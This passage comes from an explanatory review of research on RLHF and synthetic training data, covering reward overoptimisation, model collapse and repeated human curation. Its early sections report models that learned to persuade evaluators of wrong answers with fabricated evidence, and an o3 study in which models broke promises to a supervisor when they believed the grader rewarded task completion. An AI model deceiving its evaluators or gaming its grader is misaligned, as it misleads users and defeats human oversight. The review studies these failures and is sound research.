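| Change in evaluators' approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models were barely more correct than before. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward model, made more errors when judging the trained model.

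The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find.

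Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may differ in size for current assistants. But many real raters are at least as hurried, and developers who spot-check a few answers could be misled in the same way.

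### When the reward model departs from its raters

In that experiment, the evaluators themselves approved of the wrong answers. Overoptimisation is different because it produces answers that raters would reject, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against those. Scores from both the large and small reward models rose at first. Then the large model's scores levelled off and fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

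They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If one samples n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, the gain in the large model's score is

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.75 at a distance of 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a distance of 2. It is back to 0.75 at a distance of 3, and at 4 nothing is left of it. For reinforcement learning, b × d becomes b × log d and the fall is slower. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked, compared with twice the distance when picking the best of n.

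Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from moving as far from its starting point, but didn't improve the score the large model gave it at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

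Random errors explain only part of the curve. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the apparent advantage of high-scoring answers is then real and half is luck. Quality rises by less than the scores do, but selecting for even higher scores still improves it. In the experiment quality fell, so the errors must take some other form. Perhaps the reward model makes larger mistakes on the unusual answers that training finds.

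Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the KL divergence the developer allows, K. It is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The formula closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It predicts that increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the highest achievable gain by only about 22 per cent. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the comparisons cannot support further gain, and training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula has the same form when the comparisons contain random errors, which supports the view that careless judging does limited harm.

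Both experiments treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its judge, but not the judge's own errors. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the judgements of Wen and colleagues' evaluators would still reward the wrong answers that fooled them.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can pick up a grader's mistakes one by one, from whatever earns reward. It could also learn to work out what the grader wants and do that, even when it knows its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this second behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

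Researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and OpenAI leaders who wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish.

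| | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify official reports, had a similar result. In tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

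The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots learn to side with human raters in the same way. If they do, correcting them with more feedback becomes harder. Raters who punish a dishonest answer may teach a chatbot only that this kind of dishonesty gets caught. It would then behave well when it expects people to check its answers, but might still be dishonest when it doesn't, which is when people most need protection.

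### How far the remedies go

Collecting new comparisons in every round can correct a reward model's mistakes, but not the biases of its raters. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators judged new answers from the trained model and approved more of them than before. Another round of training on those judgements would have rewarded the same persuasive errors.

Penalties for length or style take less work, because developers can apply them without collecting new judgements. They work best when the bias is known and easy to measure. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length penalty did not stop overoptimisation in methods such as DPO, and may have made it worse. A plausible reason is that models can exploit features other than length, so more confident or more flattering answers may still earn more reward.

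Better raters address the source of the problem. People who checked more carefully could see the errors that crowdworkers missed in Hosking and colleagues' assertive outputs. But even experts need enough time. Wen and colleagues' students were experienced programmers with a financial incentive to be right, and they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers to the questions about passages. Judging this way is much more reliable, but too slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

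Liu and colleagues propose monitoring raters by how consistent their own judgements are, since two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. They also show that simple contracts in which pay rises in line with measured quality can encourage care. This should reduce random errors, but a rater who always prefers the confident answer is consistent and would pass the check.

To reduce sycophancy, developers could have one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Lambert, who credits the AI researcher John Schulman with inspiring the idea, considers its value an open question. The arrangement is also awkward in long conversations, because the prompt writer would have to wait for the judge to choose an answer before writing the next message.

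Sharma and colleagues came close to testing what happens when the rater is not the user. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, then asked crowdworkers, who were not that user and had no internet access, to compare a flattering answer with a truthful one. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Using a separate rater removes the rater's wish to hear that they are right, but the rater may still lack the knowledge to recognise a false answer.

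AI assistance might help human judges by pointing out flaws in an answer, writing tests for a program or presenting the case against a claim. There is room for better judging. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. The chosen answer was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. With a perfect judge of truthfulness, this fell to about 25 per cent, so the model had often written a truthful answer that the reward model scored lower. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it also reduced sycophancy, though by much less.

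However, an AI assistant can introduce its own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. A small model trained with a judge that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a judge that played them down.

In a 2024 review of the field, Wen and colleagues found that few researchers had tested AI assistance on answers that were wrong in subtle, misleading ways. Their own study tested a different aid, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that its output is flawed. The detector was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled the students.

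## Can human selection stop models degrading on AI-generated text?

Selecting a model's better outputs for training can stop the next model from getting worse, and can even improve it, if the selector is more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. In the main experiments on this, however, programs and models did the selecting rather than people. The experiments also used text that a model wrote for training, whereas the original worry was about AI text that spreads across the web and ends up in the next pretraining corpus, which RLHF doesn't remove.

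### Training on nothing but model output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known test of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the cycle.

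They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When later models saw none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly. A perplexity of 28 is still far better than the model's 115 before it trained on the articles, so the later models had learned much of the task.

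The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with doubtful architectural history. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data. Rare material can disappear quickly. If a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's items on average, and the next model trains on a thousand of those items, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase.

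### Adding to the original data instead of replacing it

In that experiment, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, each from scratch, on short children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

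The growing size of the dataset did not fully explain the difference. When the data was replaced each time with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is

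c × n

where c is the error of the first model, trained only on real data. If the data accumulates, the error is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the first formula gives 10c and the second gives 1.55c. The second never exceeds about 1.64c, however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the model and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error.

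The damage is bounded, but the model in this proof can still end up as much as 64 per cent worse than the first one. The image experiments showed a similar partial loss. When data accumulated, models that generated faces kept the main kinds of variation but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

The children's stories also complicate any conclusion about human data. They were the fixed original dataset that kept the models stable, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a compatible result for networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setting, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, if that other model learns only from stable sources.

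### What counts as collapse?

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some are based on whether average error rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Others are based on changes in the variety of outputs, such as the loss of rare examples or the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. Another is based on whether extra data still improves a model at the expected rate.

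Researchers can therefore read the same result as evidence for or against collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. A later paper, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

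Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic rise in average error unlikely, because existing text stays online after a model is trained and developers can keep the human text they have already collected. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. This matters for human selection, which might keep average quality high but do nothing to preserve rare material. Two of the researchers also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their assessment of that research is not independent.

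### How much of the web is AI-written?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of how many web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. About 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained such text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, it would reach half of all pages by late 2029.

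AI detectors' error rates vary with language and type of site. The researchers estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human text by running them on pages archived before 2022, when there was little AI text. After correcting for those errors, they got a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent.

This figure covers all pages. The share among new pages is probably higher, since many older pages predate ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that the share among newly published English articles rose sharply at first, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share among all pages can still rise, because the new pages being added have a higher share of AI text than the older ones.

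AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group and 11.6 per cent of pages in the most connected group. The least connected group includes many small businesses and personal sites. Links are a rough form of human selection, since people usually choose which sites to link to. A developer who favoured well-connected sites would collect less AI text, but would also lose much of the human writing on obscure subjects.

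The web is therefore very different from the experiments in which synthetic data replaces all other data. Developers also filter what they collect, so a training corpus can contain much less AI text than the web. It can contain much more if they add their own synthetic data.

### Why selection can help

A model's answers vary in quality, so if something picks out the good ones, a model can learn from a better set than it usually produces. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured how much a model could gain from this selection. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1 per cent of the correct values.

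The model's single answer was right 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, the best candidate was right 60.4 per cent of the time, but the one it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2 per cent of the time. The model could often produce a right answer, but its own probabilities did not reliably identify which candidate was right.

An outside check makes those answers usable. In the first version of the paper, Feng and colleagues trained new models from scratch on the old model's answers for a million matrices. A model trained on unselected answers was right 14.5 per cent of the time, less often than the old model. A model trained on the best of 50 candidate answers for each matrix was right 33.4 per cent of the time. Another, trained on 12 million answers that were all within 1 per cent of the correct values, was right 50.1 per cent of the time.

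The matrix experiment shows that the answers included good ones, but not that a judge without the solution could pick them out, because the program that judged them had already calculated the correct eigenvalues. It therefore doesn't test the explanation people often give for such results, that judging is easier than producing, as it was for the simulated backflip.

### How good does the selector have to be?

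Feng and colleagues also proved how accurate selection must be in a simplified setting. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The selector keeps a share φ (phi) of the right answers and a share ψ (psi) of the wrong ones. Training on the selected answers succeeds if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The right answers that the selector keeps make up a fraction (1 − p) × φ of all answers, and the wrong answers it keeps make up a fraction p × ψ. Most of the kept answers are right exactly when p is below the formula's threshold.

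Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 450 of them are wrong, so p is 0.45.

| Selection | Right answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | Threshold for p | What the next model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 550 right, 450 wrong |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 440 right, 90 wrong |
| Bad | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 220 right, 270 wrong |

Good selection would still work if almost 80 per cent of the answers were wrong. Bad selection is worse than none, because it turns a majority of right answers into a minority. This could happen if raters find the wrong answers more persuasive.

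The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A strict selector that keeps 8 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones therefore has the same threshold as the good selector in the table, but it needs ten times as many answers to produce the same amount of data.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions, namely that the task is to sort items into two classes, the model is linear, and the supply of synthetic data is unlimited. Under these conditions, the new model is always right below the threshold and always wrong above it. Real questions usually have many possible wrong answers, so even when the majority is wrong, its members may not agree on the same wrong answer.

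The selector also makes its mistakes at random. Whether it keeps an answer depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the subject or what else it has kept. Human raters make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. A group of raters might reject 80 per cent of wrong answers overall and still accept nearly all the wrong answers about tax law. The average would look safe, but the next model could learn the errors about tax.

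With limited data, the boundary is less sharp. In simulations with a mediocre selector, models trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more, presumably because the selector's mistakes accumulated. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) similarly finds, for linear regression, that the short-term benefit depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the selector's bias and strictness.

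The matrix model, in contrast, tolerated more errors than the theorem suggests. The researchers let a random share of the wrong answers past an otherwise perfect check. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the old one until that share reached roughly half. Since the old model was wrong 80 per cent of the time, the formula puts the limit at about a quarter. The difference is probably because more than half of the wrong answers were within 2 per cent of the correct values, so the model could still learn something from them.

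### When the stronger model selects worse

For most writing there is no answer key. Feng and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary writing with 307,000 news articles, each with a summary by a professional. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of the articles and summaries, then had it summarise all of them. Three selectors each chose some of these summaries to train a new copy of Llama 2:

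- a program that kept the summaries sharing the most words with the professional ones
- Llama 3, which had also trained on the task and wrote better summaries by the same measure
- Llama 2 itself

Both models kept the summaries that they found most probable.

Selection by the word-overlap program worked best. A model trained on the eighth of the summaries it ranked highest was better than one trained on the complete set of professional summaries. Llama 2's own selection also produced a better model than the original. Llama 3's selection worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better than Llama 2.

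The researchers suggest that Llama 2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from, while the probability Llama 3 assigned to each of Llama 2's summaries had little to do with its quality. A model that writes well evidently won't always choose well among another model's summaries. Llama 2's success doesn't show that a model can improve without new information, because the selected summaries covered articles it hadn't trained on.

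The result for the word-overlap program needs some caution, because the program selected for word overlap with professional summaries and the final test measured the same thing. A reader might not have preferred the new model's summaries. The program also needed a professional summary of every article before it could select anything, so it didn't reduce the amount of human writing required.

### Answer keys and physics simulators

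In their theorem, Amin and colleagues assume a perfect check but only a weak source of fresh answers. They tested their method on Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. The model answered 7,000 school mathematics problems and 374 programming problems, and trained on its own answers for five rounds. The table shows the percentage of new problems it then solved.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
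|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Solutions written by people, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| Own answers, unselected | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Own answers, correct ones only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Own correct answers plus fresh answers to unsolved problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |

In mathematics, the model's own correct answers were as useful for training as solutions written by people, though the model had five rounds of training on its own answers and only one on the human solutions. In programming, training on the human solutions made the model slightly worse, perhaps because there were so few of them.

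The fresh answers in the last row came from another copy of the starting model, which had more attempts at the unsolved problems. No person or stronger model supplied them, so nearly all the outside information came from the answer key and the programming tests.

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, corrected a model's outputs instead of discarding the bad ones. The model generated a human figure's movements from a written description. Over 50 generations, each new version trained on the original recordings plus movements generated by the previous version. With only 64 recordings and an equal number of generated movements, quality and variety deteriorated. Figures put a leg through the floor or moved in ways unrelated to the description.

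In another run, a physics simulator first replaced each generated movement with the closest one that a body could perform. Quality then stayed stable and eventually became comparable to a model trained only on the recordings. Gillman and colleagues chose a simulator because correction by people would be too slow for large datasets. They left language models to future work, and it is hard to see what could replace the simulator for an essay or a piece of advice.

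They also tried a simpler correction on handwritten digits, replacing each generated image with the nearest of 16 typical versions of that digit. The digits stayed legible, whereas many became unreadable without correction. But this method prevents errors by pulling every image towards a standard shape, so it would also remove unusual but legible digits.

### Does this validate RLHF?

The first version of *Beyond Model Collapse*, from June 2024, directly connected its results to human feedback. Its subtitle said that scaling up with synthetic data "requires reinforcement", and its abstract concluded that the results validated "popular approaches like RLHF". Feng and colleagues called their mathematical selection rule "RLHF-Pruning" and treated a perfect check as equivalent to human supervision. A 2024 workshop abstract repeated the claim about RLHF.

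The version published at a machine-learning conference in 2025 changed "reinforcement" to "verification" in the title, renamed the rule "Verification-Pruning", and dropped the claim about RLHF from the abstract. The new wording fits the evidence better because no person judged any of the outputs in these experiments.

| Experiment | What judged or corrected the outputs | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
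| Matrices, *Beyond Model Collapse* | A program that knew the correct values | The program |
| News summaries, *Beyond Model Collapse* | Word overlap with professional summaries, Llama 3 or Llama 2 | The articles and professional summaries |
| Mathematics, Amin and colleagues | A comparison with known answers | The problems and answers |
| Programming, Amin and colleagues | Automatic tests | The problems and tests |
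| Human movement, Gillman and colleagues | A physics simulator | The recordings and the simulator |

People still mattered in all five, by writing answers, tests and programs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering "as done in RLHF" among the questions they left for later. Two recent papers describe the wider literature in similar terms. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) says that models fail when they train on their own output in a closed loop but succeed when they have a firm check, such as running the code. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that selected synthetic data can beat unselected data and sometimes a full human-written dataset, but the evidence it cites is the work of Feng and Amin and their colleagues.

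RLHF also uses a weaker kind of judgement than a program that checks answers, because the program can reject every answer to a problem, while a rater comparing two wrong answers still has to prefer one. If a model is wrong 75 per cent of the time, both answers will be wrong in 56 per cent of pairs. Even a perfect rater would then mostly choose wrong answers, while a perfect program would keep only right ones. Showing the rater eight answers instead of two reduces the chance that all are wrong to 10 per cent, but each judgement then takes longer.

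Human selection may still work. The theorem applies to any selector that keeps right answers at a high enough rate, and people can do that on questions they understand. To apply it to RLHF, researchers would need to measure φ and ψ for real raters on each kind of question, then train several generations of models on the answers those raters chose.

### Feedback on a model doesn't clean the next corpus

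Even perfect selection by raters would not keep AI-generated text out of the next model's pretraining corpus. Their choices would improve the model whose answers they compared, but the corpus includes web pages they have never seen. Some of those pages come from older models, other companies' models, or models prompted to produce spam.

Feedback does affect future training data indirectly. If it makes a chatbot more accurate, the text that people copy from the chatbot to the web will be more accurate too. Developers who use a post-trained model to write synthetic data get the same benefit. Any bad habits the chatbot learned from its raters will enter the training data in the same way.

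To clean the corpus itself, developers have to judge its documents, but there are too many for people to read. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words, which would take 500 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Instead, people can judge a sample and train a classifier to imitate them, much as a reward model imitates raters. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier in a similar way to mark toxic sentences before pretraining.

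A reward model from RLHF is a poor ready-made filter for this purpose. It was trained on comparisons of chatbot answers and may be unreliable on court records, forum arguments or poetry. It might also score a smooth page written by a chatbot higher than an awkward one by somebody who knows the subject. In the theorem's terms, that would raise ψ and lower φ.

A filter can only keep or discard text already in the corpus, so it cannot restore what has been lost. Keeping the original human text protects rare material better, and Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping even a tenth of it greatly reduced the damage. *Position* points out that the leading companies already have large collections of text from before AI writing was common. Those collections preserve old knowledge and unusual phrasing but contain nothing about later events.

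## Where does repeated human selection lead?

Repeated selection moves a model towards whatever the people doing the selecting prefer. In the simplest mathematical analyses, the final model produces only the outputs they like best. If they misjudge which outputs are good, the model ends up producing the ones they wrongly prefer. Adding a fixed supply of human-made data to every round limits this drift, but it is the data that preserves variety, while selection continues to reduce it. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about idealised training loops and experiments that use programs in place of people.

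### Picking the best, round after round

The image generator Midjourney answers each prompt with four pictures, and users can ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from outputs that people picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues work out what happens if this continues for many generations of models.

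In this setup, a person sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's chance of being picked proportional to exp(reward). With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next language model trains only on the picked outputs and reproduces their distribution perfectly. The reward people assign to each output stays the same throughout.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) keeps rising towards the highest value the first model could reach, while its variance falls to zero. The gain in each round is at least

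(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) / exp(highest reward)

The variance appears in this formula because picking the best outputs changes the mix more when the outputs differ more in quality, and has no effect when they are all equally good. Each improvement reduces the variation that later improvements depend on.

When K is very large, each round of selection multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t rounds, the multiplier is exp(t × reward), as in the ideal RLHF solution with β = 1/t. The table continues the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

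| Rounds of selection | Equivalent β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.06% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | less than 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The variance of the reward rises from 0.33 to 0.58 after one round, because C becomes common before A has disappeared. By the fifth round it has fallen to 0.03. Someone who checked for lost variety after only one round could therefore miss the later decline.

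A smaller K slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. One round can make an output at most K times as common as it was. If people choose between only two answers at a time (K = 2), C rises from 5 to 8 per cent in the first round instead of to 21 per cent.

Variety survives only among outputs that tie for the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. But a small change in people's rewards can lead to a very different final model, as Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. For example, two answers that start out equally common stay that way if their rewards are equal, but if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher, it is about 22,000 times as common as the other after 1,000 rounds.

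Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. An image classifier scored the generated pictures in place of people. When pictures scored higher for looking like planes, the generator was making almost only planes by the tenth round.

They then rewarded pictures that the classifier could place confidently in any class. This reward did not favour any class directly, but the mix of classes became more and more uneven, presumably because the classifier was surer about some classes than others. People who only mean to pick the clearest picture could reduce the range of subjects in the same way.

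### How real data limits the drift

In another version of the loop, each round's training data combines new picks with real data. Suppose that picks make up a share s of the data, and that no output is currently more than M times as common as it is in the real data. Selection can make an output at most K times more common, so after the next round no output can be more than

(1 − s) + s × K × M

times as common as in the real data. If the loop starts from a model that matches the real data, M begins at 1. It can then never exceed (1 − s) / (1 − s × K), as long as s is less than 1/K.

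When people choose from four outputs and their picks make up 10 per cent of the data, no output becomes more than 1.5 times as common as in the real data. At 20 per cent, the limit is 4 times. At 25 per cent or more, this argument gives no limit. Ferbach and colleagues state the result as a bound on the KL divergence from the real data, and that bound is the logarithm of the limit given here. They also prove that the average of exp(reward) ends up higher than in the real data, so selection still has an effect.

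The three-answer example shows the compromise. Suppose K is very large and the original mix of answers supplies half of every round's data. C then rises from 5 to 41 per cent and stays there, while A settles at 40 per cent and B at 19. If the original mix supplies 90 per cent of the data, C reaches only 7 per cent.

The result on CIFAR-10 was similar. When two-thirds of the data in each round was real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues prove that keeping picks below the same share, 1/K, also makes the loop stable. The loop then has a single end point, and a small change in people's rewards moves it only slightly.

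The stabilising data does not have to come from people, because the proofs also hold for a fixed set of the first model's outputs. The data needs to stay the same while the model changes. It has the same role as the reference model in RLHF, and it keeps the model close to human writing only if people wrote the data.

### Towards what the judge believes

Ferbach and colleagues study a loop in which reward is whatever people like, so people can't be wrong about it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues, covers selection where there is a right answer that the judge may get wrong.

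The mathematical setting is linear regression, in which a model estimates how strongly each of several inputs affects an outcome. The judge has a belief about the correct values and accepts a generated data point only if the point is close enough to what that belief predicts. The next model trains only on the accepted points.

After one round of selection, the new model's error is mainly random error from limited data and bias from the judge's mistakes. Selection reduces the random error by removing points far from what the judge expects, but it also passes the judge's bias on to the model. A round therefore helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias. This is most likely when the first model had little real data to learn from and the judge is nearly right.

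Over many rounds, random error can fade, but the judge's bias remains. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges on the judge's belief if the number of accepted points grows without limit. A stricter judge makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

An example without random error shows how this can look like success. Suppose the true value is 10, the judge believes it is 11, and the model's first estimate is 6. Each round shrinks the gap between the model's estimate and the judge's belief by 30%.

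| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the judge's belief | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 10.16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 10.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 11.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The error shrinks for five rounds because the truth lies between the model's starting point and the judge's belief. Then the model passes the truth and the error grows towards 1. The judge sees improvement in every round, so only someone with independent knowledge of the truth would know when to stop. A model that started at 10.2 would get worse in every round. The same judge can therefore improve a weak model and worsen one that is already more accurate than the judge.

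Yi and colleagues also tested selection on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a second model scored how real the generated images looked, and the researchers kept the top 10 per cent for each digit. They assessed quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better.

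With selection, the score improved quickly and then levelled off, with a best of 21.17. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without selection, the images deteriorated badly.

Most of the new information came from real images, because the judge model had trained on all 60,000 of them. When the judge trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse. Even the best judge tended to reject the kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly, which probably limited the final score.

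Their other test followed the design of Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment, using word overlap to judge the summaries, but ran for 15 rounds. It used a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while training on unselected summaries brought no real improvement.

This shows that repeated selection can help a language model, but it doesn't test the effect of a biased judge, because the final test again used the judge's own measure.

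In RLHF, the judge is usually the reward model. Its scores reflect the raters' mistakes as well as its own, such as scoring long or confident answers too highly. By this theory, more rounds would bring the language model closer to what the reward model scores highly, including these mistakes, even if the early rounds had made it more accurate.

### When people disagree or cheat

Everyone in these loops has the same preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) instead describes a hypothetical company that pays people to use a rival's product and deliberately pick bad outputs. The rival then trains on a mixture of honest and malicious picks.

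The outcome depends partly on the covariance between the two groups' rewards, which is positive if both groups tend to like the same outputs. The average reward still rises if the saboteurs are careless and favour generally good outputs. If the covariance is negative, the proof no longer guarantees improvement, and the average may fall or fluctuate.

Suppose that in the three-answer example malicious users reverse the rewards, giving A 2, B 1 and C 0. If K is very large, C still takes over completely as long as malicious users make less than about 12 per cent of the choices. Above that share, A never disappears from the training data, because when A is rare, malicious users pick it about seven times as often as it appears.

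If malicious users make 30 per cent of the choices, the model eventually gives answer C about 76 per cent of the time and answer A about 24 per cent. The compromise, B, disappears even though it is neither group's least favourite, because each group mostly picks its own favourite when it has plenty of answers to choose from.

The calculation would be the same if the second group were sincere people with different tastes. Selection by a divided public can therefore preserve variety, but only as a mixture of the groups' favourites. A single reward model would instead give each answer one score, and B might score well because nobody strongly objects to it.

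Zhao and colleagues model disagreement differently. Each output has an average reward, and individual raters' reactions vary randomly around it. If K is very large, the output with the highest average of exp(reward) wins. An answer that everyone rates at 1 has an average of 2.72. An answer that half of people rate at 2 and half at 0 has an average of 4.19, so it would win even though both answers have the same average reward. People who love an answer pick it very often, while people who dislike it can only decline to pick it.

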